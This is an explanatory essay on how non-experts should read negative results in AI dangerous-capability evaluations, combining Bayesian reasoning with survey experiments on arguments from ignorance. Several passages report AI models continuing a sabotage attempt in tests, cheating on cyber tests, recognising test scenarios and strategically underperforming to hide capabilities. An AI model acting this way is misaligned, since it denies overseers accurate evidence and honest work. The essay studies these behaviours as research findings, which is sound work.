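# How Non-Experts Read "No Evidence of Danger" in AI Safety Reports

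## What a safety report says when a danger was not found

Companies that build large AI models usually test them for dangerous abilities before release and publish some of the results. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, check whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack. Often the testers do not find the ability they were looking for. The company then has to describe that result in writing, and officials, journalists and customers who could not have run the test themselves have to decide what they can conclude about the model from that description.

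### Tests, thresholds and cards

The tests vary a good deal. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) draws on multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers and try to get useful help from the model. Google DeepMind also looked at early results from an outside trial of laboratory work, which compared novices who had AI models with those who had only the internet.

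That trial measured uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the other tools they have. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose expressing uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people working with the model and H is the performance of people working without it. If 10 people in 100 manage a task with a search engine, and 20 in a similar 100 manage it with the model, U is 2. A value of 1 means that the model added nothing. If nobody can do the task without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning sign in itself. The comparison with other tools matters because a model can recite a textbook accurately and still give no uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

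A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A model reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if, in a set of reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". Developers set out their thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and noted that most risk management in the field is still voluntary.

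Developers publish the results in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Google calls it a "model card", and Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists more than a dozen for Gemini models dated 2026 alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, runs to more than 300 pages. Cards also change after publication. Anthropic issued that one on 9 June 2026, and on 25 June it corrected the executive summary's description of one category of risk from "low" to "very low".

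Safety reports have a wider readership than their length might suggest. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that findings from the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, will inform policy decisions. Campaigners read the cards closely. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) tabulates which dangers each company tested for and what it reported, with page references to the cards. Journalists notice when a card is missing. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, Fortune (2025) contrasted the omission with the company's promise at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments.

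### Four kinds of sentence

Samadi (2026) argues in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that a score or red-team result becomes consequential once a card turns it into a claim about capability, release or remaining risk. When testers did not find the danger, that claim tends to take one of four forms, which can sound interchangeable but are about different things.

"The model did not demonstrate meaningful uplift" means that in a test, with certain tasks and certain people, performance with the model did not beat the comparison by an amount the testers thought important. In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro "shows no significant uplift versus prior models" in its ability to manipulate people harmfully. According to the same line of the report, the model did better at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI. So there was some uplift on the ordinary definition,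 but Google did not see a significant increase over its own earlier models. Readers can easily miss this distinction if they skim past the words "versus prior models".

"We found no evidence that" describes the result of a search. Google used a version of it in the same report, writing that its results on weapons "do not show evidence that" Gemini 3 Pro would help less well-resourced attackers enough to cause additional severe harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026) tested four Claude models as research agents, using a suite of 297 scenarios, and "found no examples of unprompted research sabotage". This means that the people who looked saw none in the places they looked, with the instruments they had. One of the instruments, an AI grader, did flag some cases, but staff reviewed these by hand and attributed them to grader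 error. The finding also covers only unprompted sabotage. When the institute placed the models in the middle of a sabotage attempt, one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, actively continued it 7% of the time. The institute wrote that the clean result was not enough to conclude that models will never undermine safety work, partly because all four models could tell its scenarios from real use when asked.

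A search can miss the very thing it is meant to find. In an account of models that cheat on its cybersecurity tests, the UK AI Security Institute states that, to the best of its knowledge, its published results include no undetected cheating. The qualification matters because the institute would have no record of cheating that nobody caught. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of the institute's work by the trade body techUK, uses the impersonal wording "there is no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour", which leaves out who looked and where.

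"The threshold was not reached" means that a result fell below a limit the developer set. Google DeepMind entered "CCL not reached" for Gemini 3 Pro in all five areas it assessed in November 2025, but the model was much closer to the threshold in some areas than in others. In machine-learning research, its overall score was well below even the alert threshold, a lower level meant to give early warning. In cybersecurity, the model had met the alert threshold. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google's benchmark but completed none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish.

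Companies can also change the thresholds themselves. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of the framework between May 2024 and April 2026, and the company said it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions in the September 2025 version. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The later Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger it under the revised framework, although Google DeepMind reported that it beat Deep Think on one set of biology questions and showed no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google describes the new framework as better calibrated to real-world harm, and it may well be. But someone who reads only "not reached" cannot tell how much of the change in the result comes from the model and how much from the revised threshold. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future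 of Life Institute makes a related criticism of Meta, urging it to make its thresholds measurable.

"We cannot rule out" means that the test was too limited to establish whether the model has the ability. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the weapons threshold, and later concluded from further analysis that it had not. That revision did not require the model to change. Google also uses "cannot rule out being at the CCL" as a formal label, and adds safeguards to models that receive it. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

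### Serious help below the threshold

Anthropic's June 2026 card is a good test of whether a reader has distinguished these claims. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 is for vetted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic judges in the executive summary that the model does not cross its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In the next sentence, it adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

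Both statements can be true because of how Anthropic defines its thresholds. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them. Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model crosses this threshold, and treats Mythos 5 as if it does. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Speeding up the work of a team that already has its experts is serious help, but it isn't enough to cross CB-2.

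The evidence was close enough that Anthropic called the decision "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant-disease specialists and three general microbiologists, were each paired with a specialist in language models and given 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic weighed this against the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment. The model extended published knowledge but rarely produced anything that reviewers thought new, and it carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. The company also had no laboratory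 check on whether the model's biological designs would work.

It concluded that the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons was low, higher than for any of its previous models, and significantly uncertain. "Did not cross the threshold" is an accurate summary of one part of that judgment. (The card no longer covers the newest model in the family, for which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September.)

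### A specimen sentence

A useful example is the sentence "the model did not demonstrate meaningful uplift." The wording is generic, not quoted from a particular card. It is short and sounds technical, and a company can write it in good faith and still leave readers with several things to find out.

The version tested is not always the one released. Google DeepMind ran its full set of weapons tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited further tests on the final one, having found no material change in capability between them. All the results in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) come from a "near-final" version. Anthropic ran its red-teaming and uplift trials on an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5, trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. It expected the final model to have broadly similar dangerous abilities but did not compare the two directly. These may all be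 reasonable choices, since large trials take time and models change until shortly before release. Tests can also leave out the safeguards around a model. OpenAI notes in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card that one group of its safety evaluations covers only the model's own behaviour, not the other layers of protection.

A trial's result also depends on who takes part. Outside testers told Google DeepMind that Gemini 3 Pro might save technically trained users time on chemical and biological tasks, but that it was of minimal and sometimes negative use to less trained ones. A trial that recruited only beginners could therefore miss a benefit to trained users. The number of participants matters too. In Anthropic's chemical trial, seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet.

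How hard the testers tried is often the most difficult thing for outsiders to learn. The effort to bring out a model's best performance, through better instructions, extra tools or repeated attempts, is called elicitation. Anthropic found in its chemical tests that users got more capability out of a model when they brought more expertise and elicitation. The critique *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that companies do too little elicitation, underestimate their models as a result, and share too little for outsiders to judge how bad the problem is.

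Finally, "meaningful" needs a number or at least a definition. The same critique faults OpenAI for not explaining how its test results supported its statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, or what results would have led it to a different conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry anyone. By that standard, the imaginary model from earlier, which doubled the number of people who completed the task from 10 to 20 in 100, did not demonstrate meaningful uplift.

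Specialists find the same gaps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on Google's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. They could not establish whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools and guardrails. They also could not find a definition of severe harm, so they wrote one themselves.

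A reader with less time will probably fill the gaps without noticing. The step from "no evidence of X was found" to "X is not the case" is the absence-of-evidence inference. A reader who applies it to the specimen sentence goes from "the model did not demonstrate meaningful uplift" to "the model does not give meaningful uplift". The wording hardly changes, but the first statement describes a finished test with a limited number of participants, while the second covers everyone who may ever use the model. Logicians call an argument that rests on this step an argument from ignorance. The name is too harsh, since such an argument can be strong or weak, depending largely on how likely the test was to detect the danger if it was there.

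## How much a negative test should reassure

The motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false as a general rule, though it is a fair warning against claiming proof. People who distrust the absence-of-evidence inference often cite it. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used it in 2002 about the weapons of mass destruction that United Nations inspectors had failed to find in Iraq. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives the counterexample of a cabin in the snow. A bear that visited would probably have left tracks, so someone who looks and sees none has a reason to think that no bear came.

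### When a failed search counts as evidence

Stephens's argument assumes that tracks are more likely if a bear has visited than if it hasn't. Clean snow must then be more likely if no bear has visited, because in either case the chance of tracks and the chance of clean snow add up to 1. Seeing clean snow therefore lowers the probability that a bear has visited, unless the observer was already certain either way.

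Clean snow is evidence against a bear only if someone has looked for tracks, since a person who stays indoors sees none whether or not there is a bear. Its value as evidence also depends on what else the observer knows. Stephens imagines a friend at the cabin who likes to cover up bear tracks. With him around, clean snow is as likely with a bear as without one, so it is no longer evidence.

Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, explain Bertrand Russell's teapot in the same way. Russell asked whether anyone should believe in a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small to detect from Earth, on the ground that nobody has disproved it. Nobody would see the teapot even if it existed, so failing to see it should leave its probability exactly where it was. (There are plenty of other reasons to doubt the teapot.)

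Most safety tests fall between the bear and teapot examples. Stephens notes that his proof shows only the direction in which a failed search should move someone's opinion, not how far.

### The arithmetic of a negative result

To work out how far, a reader needs two facts about the test. Its sensitivity is the probability that it detects a danger that is really there. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it signals a danger that is not there. If the danger exists, the test misses it with probability 1 − sensitivity. If the danger does not exist, the test correctly comes back negative with probability 1 − false-alarm rate. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is if the danger exists, divided by how probable it is if it does not:

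likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

A ratio of 1, as in the teapot example, gives no reassurance, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the more the result should reassure. In *Absence of Evidence*, Downey puts the chance that explorers would have found unicorns by now, if they existed, at 99%. The chance of finding none is then 1% if unicorns exist and 100% if they don't. The ratio is 1 to 100, so finding none is very good evidence against unicorns.

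Bayes' rule, in the form that Young and colleagues use, turns the ratio into a new opinion:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a reader thinks, before any testing, that a new model has a 20% chance of having some dangerous ability. The odds are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. If the test has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 90%, the likelihood ratio for a negative result is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives new odds of about 0.026, or a probability of about 2.6%.

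The same calculation is easier to follow with counts of models. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models like this one, 200 have the ability and 800 do not. Only the sensitivity of the test varies.

| Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 20 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 2.6% |
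| 50% | 0.53 | 100 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 11.6% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 160 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 17.4% |

In all three rows the developer can truthfully write "we found no evidence of a dangerous capability". A reader of that sentence should be much reassured in the top row and hardly at all in the bottom one, and the sentence gives no clue which row applies. (Whether lay readers do adjust for this is a matter for experiments.)

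The false-alarm rate matters much less here. Increasing it from 5% to 20% in the top row raises the answer only from 2.6% to 3.0%. The starting opinion matters more. Someone who began at 50% would end at about 9.5% after the same sensitive test, so two reasonable people can disagree about whether the same result is good enough.

System cards usually report several negative tests, and how much these reassure together depends on whether they miss for the same reason. If two tests with a sensitivity of 50% miss for unrelated reasons, two negative results lower the reader's estimate of the risk from 20% to about 6.5%. If both miss because the testers gave the model poor instructions, the second test adds almost nothing and the estimate stays near 11.6%.

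Even a long run of clean results can't rule out a low rate of dangerous behavior. *Missing data as data* gives a rule of thumb called the "rule of three". If an event never occurs in *n* observations, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0 to 3/*n*. If a model went once through the 297 scenarios in the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage suite without committing sabotage, its true rate could still be about 1%, and that figure would apply only to situations like those in the suite.

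A negative result can still be strong evidence if the search was good enough. After some researchers linked a virus called XMRV to chronic fatigue syndrome, a team checked properly blinded samples and gave its paper a title beginning "Absence of evidence". In *A cautionary tale of virus and disease*, a retrovirus specialist rightly judged that title too modest and wrote that the team had found "firm evidence of absence".

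### What decides whether an AI test would find the danger

A hospital can measure a blood test's sensitivity by running it on patients known to have the disease. AI testers rarely have a set of models known to have a dangerous ability, so readers have to judge a test's sensitivity from how the testers built it.

Elicitation, the way testers draw out a model's capabilities, probably deserves the most attention. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capabilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites 2024 work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which changing the elicitation made a much larger difference on some tasks than changing the model version. For the same reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's result as a lower bound on what the model can do, and argues that developers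 should publish it as one, together with the elicitation conditions. It also notes that models can strategically underperform on these tests, which would hide evidence of the dangers the tests are meant to detect.

Testers also have to decide how long to let a model work. The UK AI Security Institute measures this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On its narrower cybersecurity tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. A tester who stopped earlier would have recorded those tasks as failures. In trials with the security company Irregular, the institute found that newer models made better use of large budgets than older ones, so a budget that is large enough to test one generation can be far too small for the next. On a set of simulated networks, Claude Mythos Preview's performance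 was still improving at the institute's limit of 100 million tokens.

Task length also limits what a test can detect. The longest task in the institute's narrow cyber suite takes 12 hours, and the best models of spring 2026 succeeded at the longest tasks nearly every time. The suite can still show that a weak model is weak, but it cannot detect the ability to run an attack lasting several days, because it contains no task that long.

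The results of human trials depend on who takes part and what is measured. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study at Amazon in which people with limited training wrote hypothetical attack plans with and without a model. For biology, participants needed at least one college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the field. Some plans written with the model's help earned expert-level ratings for the quality of their instructions, but Amazon confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons under a stricter test that required a statistically significant improvement over public tools. The paper also summarises an earlier RAND study, which used models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference in the viability of biological attack plans, but with only 15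 teams in total it was likely to detect only a very large difference.

The choice of comparison group can also hide an effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial of whether Reflection's model gave novices more help with planning than Kimi K3, another company's model. If both models helped novices substantially more than a search engine would, this comparison would not reveal it. The trial also involved no laboratory work, and Reflection states that the study was not statistically significant.

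An unrealistic test can overstate or understate the danger. A written test may overstate it by leaving out the hands-on work and troubleshooting at which many real projects fail. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks are easier targets than real ones because they lack some security features, so a model that breaks into one might still fail against a well-defended company. Failure on an easier test is more reassuring than failure on a harder one, provided that the testers drew out the model's full abilities.

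Treating every weakness in a test as a sign of something concealed goes too far. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that limits in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. A negative result from even the poor test in the table's bottom row lowers the reader's estimate slightly from 20%.

### A trial with two accurate summaries

The best public example of a hard-to-interpret negative result is a randomized trial of laboratory work that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions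 over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and staff assessed the results without knowing who had used AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so blocked requests cannot explain the outcome.

The team's preregistered main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with AI greatly reducing novices' success or more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that with so few people finishing,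 "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

Hong and colleagues had planned a more sensitive trial. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and chose a sample that would give a 90% chance of detecting a gap of that size. But the tasks were much harder than they expected, and 6.6% of the group without AI succeeded. Using that rate, they calculated afterwards that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to about 12% succeeding) and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

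These chances are sensitivities, so they can go into the formula, along with the significance test's false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose a reader gave a 20% chance to a doubling of the odds and otherwise expected no effect. Learning that the result was not significant should lower that 20% to about 14%. If the reader had instead given the 20% chance to a tripling, it should fall to about 7%. The trial as planned had a 90% chance of finding the large gap it was designed to detect, so a non-significant result would have lowered a 20% chance of that gap to 2.6%. This calculation is rough because it uses only whether the result was significant and ignores everything else, including the fact that the AI group did slightly worse.

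The rest of the data, however, weakly suggest that AI helped. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, its rate was 68.8%, against 55.3% for the other group. That difference was just short of significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. When the team broke the work into smaller steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true multiple is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 85% probability that AI helped at all.

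"No significant difference" and "possible uplift" both describe this trial. The first is the result of the test the team registered in advance, and the second is a fair reading of the pooled estimate, which deserves some caution because the team chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. However, *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* points out that a non-significant difference cannot by itself distinguish a lack of evidence for an effect from evidence that there is none. The intervals are more useful because they make the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a worrying effect look very unlikely for these novices and these models, while a doubling remains possible.

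*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems at a computer, and its results were much more alarming. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, though on a long-form virology test the two groups scored about the same. This doesn't necessarily contradict the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may be unable to spot a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and 40% of their AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Yet the participants who used AI most were no more successful at cell culture than the others, so encouraging people to use it more might not have changed much.

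The result surprised specialists, which suggests it was informative. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and experienced forecasters to predict it. Their median forecasts were 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the outcome, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest revision seems right given the trial's statistical power, especially since an outbreak depends on much more than novices' laboratory skills.

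The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026. It began with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, counts four frontier models released while it was running (METR, 2026). He adds that outsiders can take months to build the tools that make a model more useful, and that many participants may be slow to learn how to use it well. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

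A trial of 2025 models would have come out much the same whether or not a 2026 model could give novices serious help, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. It is not exactly 1, because the trial also showed how rarely novices finish such work on their own, and some of what held them back will hold back users of newer models too. But the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's decision in June 2026 to treat Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with a basic technical background. After seeing the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median forecast that 7% of an AI-assisted group would finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Righetti would like such trials to be run about twice a year.

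## How lay readers judge arguments from missing evidence

People without technical training consider how good a search was before concluding there was nothing to find, at least when someone tells them about the search. The experiments that showed this used arguments about medicines, food, disease and everyday records such as library catalogues. None used an AI safety report, but they tested the same inference from missing evidence.

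### Degrees of conviction

Logic textbooks traditionally present the argument from ignorance as a mistake, with examples such as "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) replies that such examples are weak because of their content, and that other arguments of the same form are sound enough. For example, "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" can be convincing if people have tested the drug properly. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) argues that the ghost argument is weak because nobody has a test that would reliably detect a ghost, and because most people have little reason to believe in ghosts to begin with.

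People who judge these arguments as probability theory recommends should respond to the amount of evidence and to their prior beliefs. They should also usually find a negative argument (no toxic effect appeared, so the drug is not toxic) weaker than a positive one (a toxic effect appeared, so it is). Suppose half the drugs tested are harmful, and a test catches half of the harmful drugs and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A flagged drug then has a 91% chance of being harmful, while a drug that passes has only a 66% chance of being harmless. When a drug is equally likely to be harmful or harmless before testing, the positive argument is stronger whenever the test does better than chance and is better at clearing harmless drugs than at catching harmful ones. Many clinical tests meet both conditions, so people are often right to find a sign of harm more convincing than the absence of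 one.

Oaksford and Hahn checked all three predictions with written dialogues on two topics. They varied the number of tests (one or 50) and how strongly characters expressed a prior belief, in lines such as "I weakly believe that this drug has no side effects". Participants' judgments changed as predicted in each case.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, worried that the contrast between one test and 50 had been obvious to everyone, so they varied the source of the evidence. They gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University dialogues about privatised transport, cloning, environmental law and how children learn language. In one, Brenda tells Adam that privatising public transport is beneficial, and cites either a newspaper interview with a research body or a television interview with passers-by. Participants rated how convinced Adam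 should be from 0 to 10.

Arguments from the better source averaged 5.58, and those from the worse source 3.21. The other effects were statistically significant but very small. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, and the average rose from 4.32 to 4.47 when the listener was already "fairly convinced". The comparison between positive and negative arguments is also only loosely related to missing evidence. In the negative version of the transport dialogue, the speaker argues that privatisation is not beneficial, which isn't quite the same as having looked for benefits and found none.

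A second experiment, with 72 undergraduates, came closer to a failed search because it tested arguments based on something's absence from records. Hahn and colleagues illustrate the idea with a staff picnic whose organiser reports that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, you can't infer anything about Smith's plans, but if everybody has replied, he is coming. In between, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies. The students judged similar arguments about a library catalogue, a hospital's medical notes, a train timetable and a newspaper archive.

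Their ratings varied considerably with the kind of record. They always rated an argument from silence below a plain positive statement, but they did not treat it as worthless. Arguments with the same shape as the one about ghosts (no record that it isn't so, therefore it is so) averaged 3.36 out of 10. The library argument, that a book is probably on the shelf if the catalogue doesn't list it as off the shelf, averaged 6.16. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, later extended the approach to three classic fallacies, including circular arguments, and again found that the arguments varied in strength, although textbooks had treated each fallacy as a single error.

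These experiments show that people's judgments tend to move in the right direction, but not that they move far enough. The 2005 dialogues contain no figures for calculating how convinced Adam should be, so a participant could rank a good source above a poor one and still be far too reassured by both.

### A complete record and a thorough search

The largest study of how the public handles "no evidence" claims is Cummings (2015), *The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health*. She argues that people can safely infer "there is no harm" from "there is no evidence of harm" only when two conditions hold. The first, epistemic closure, is that the body of knowledge on the subject is complete, so a real harm would appear in it. The second, exhaustive search, is that someone has looked through all of it.

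*Arguing from Ignorance* (Cummings, 2020) describes a traveller who reads the timetable entry for the Belfast to Dublin train, sees stops only at Dundalk and Drogheda, and tells a friend that it doesn't stop at Newry. She has no direct information about Newry, but her conclusion is safe because timetables usually list every stop and she has read the whole entry. It would be unsafe if either condition failed.

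Cummings's medical example is a 1987 study of scrapie, a brain disease of sheep. Researchers had spent 15 years studying Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a human brain disease, in France and had reviewed the world literature. They found no evidence that scrapie passes to humans. She thinks they were entitled to conclude that it does not, because the long study made the record reasonably complete and the review meant they had searched it.

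Together the two conditions determine a search's sensitivity, the chance that it would detect a real danger. If there is a 90% chance that a real danger would have left a trace in the record and a 90% chance that the searchers would notice it, the sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If either chance drops to 20%, the sensitivity drops to 18%, and if both do, it drops to 4%. So a reader who learns that one condition has failed should lose most of the reassurance, and learning that the other has failed too should make much less difference.

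Dangerous-capability evaluations can fail in two ways. If the elicitation was poor, a dangerous ability will leave no trace in the results, however carefully the testers read them. If the tests were good but the testers read only a sample of the transcripts, they may miss a trace that is there. For a new model, a complete search is probably harder to achieve than good elicitation. Researchers had 15 years to observe scrapie and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, whereas developers usually publish a system card when they release the model.

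### What 879 people concluded

For *Public health reasoning*, Cummings (2013) sent a postal questionnaire to members of the British public and analysed answers from 879 people aged 18 to 65. About two thirds were women, two thirds had a university education and 90% were white British. The questionnaire drew on 24 scenarios about four kinds of reasoning, and eight of these concerned arguments from ignorance. Two public health consultants had checked the scenarios for plausibility, and two linguists had checked that an ordinary reader could follow them.

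The eight passages covered every combination of a complete or incomplete record with a thorough or limited search, once in a real case and once in an invented one. The invented passage with a complete record and a thorough search was about a new asthma drug. Its manufacturer had tested it on several thousand people, including children, in North America, the UK and Europe. A committee of independent experts considered all the available evidence and concluded that there was "no evidence that the asthma drug is unsafe". Respondents were asked whether the drug was safe for people to use. They ticked "yes", "no" or "don't know" and explained their answer. Cummings added two easy questions about facts in the passage so that people would think they were taking a reading test and wouldn't be on guard.

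The table shows how many people accepted the conclusion that the "no evidence" statement suggested.

| What the passage described | Invented case | Accepted | Real case | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record, thorough search | New asthma drug | 68.4% | Scrapie in humans | 71.4% |
| Complete record, limited search | Food additive | 33% | Genetically modified foods | 17.6% |
| Incomplete record, thorough search | Source of a food poisoning outbreak | 16.6% | Swine flu vaccine | 25.3% |
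| Incomplete record, limited search | Chemicals in factory waste | 10.3% | BSE in humans | 20% |

(Cummings does not label the first set of percentages as coming from the invented cases, but the 33% matches the figure she gives separately for the food additive. BSE, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy, is the cattle disease that later turned out to infect people.)

The clearest result is that about seven in ten people accepted the conclusion when the passage described a complete record and a thorough search (top row), while no more than a third did in any other case. Many of their explanations were good. A 25-year-old man accepted the asthma drug because tests on several thousand people of various ages had found no problems. A 50-year-old man rejected the early claims about BSE by comparing it with asbestosis, which can appear 30 years after exposure to asbestos. Several people refused to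 believe a scientist on television about the food additive because, according to the passage, he hadn't read much of the research.

The rest of the table is less consistent. Cummings writes that people rejected the conclusion most often when both conditions failed, but this is true only of the invented cases. Among the real cases, people rejected it most often for genetically modified foods, where the record was supposed to be complete. The middle two rows also swap order between the invented and real cases. This needn't count against the respondents, because if the conditions multiply, all three lower rows describe poor searches, and a sensible reader might well treat them much alike.

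To show that completeness matters by itself, Cummings compared the food additive case with the BSE case and found a significant difference. But the food additive case is invented and the BSE case is real, so they differ in more than the completeness of the record. This weakens the claim that people distinguish the two conditions. When both cases are real, the result doesn't match her prediction, since genetically modified foods, the real counterpart of the food additive, had a slightly lower acceptance rate than BSE (17.6% against 20%). When both are invented (food additive against factory waste), the result does match it.

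With only one passage in each cell, it is also hard to separate the effect of search quality from the effect of the topic. Many people already had opinions about genetically modified food and the swine flu vaccine, and Oaksford and Hahn had shown that prior belief affects these judgments. The BSE passage is the most doubtful because the British government announced in 1996 that the disease had passed to humans, so a respondent who remembered the news could reject the old "no evidence" claim without considering the search. Cummings (2013) reports that whether a scenario was real made only a minimal difference. That may be so across all 24 scenarios, but in these eight, acceptance was about twice as high for the invented food additive as for genetically modified foods, and twice as high for BSE as for the invented factory waste.

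At least one passage may not have conveyed what Cummings intended. In the food poisoning case, officials had investigated all the food processing outlets that patients mentioned, and she meant this as a thorough search. Readers had to assess the claim that there was no evidence that an abattoir was the source. One respondent objected that it wasn't clear whether anyone had investigated the local abattoirs. If others read the passage the same way, the 16.6% applies to a search of doubtful thoroughness.

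### Caution and its explanation

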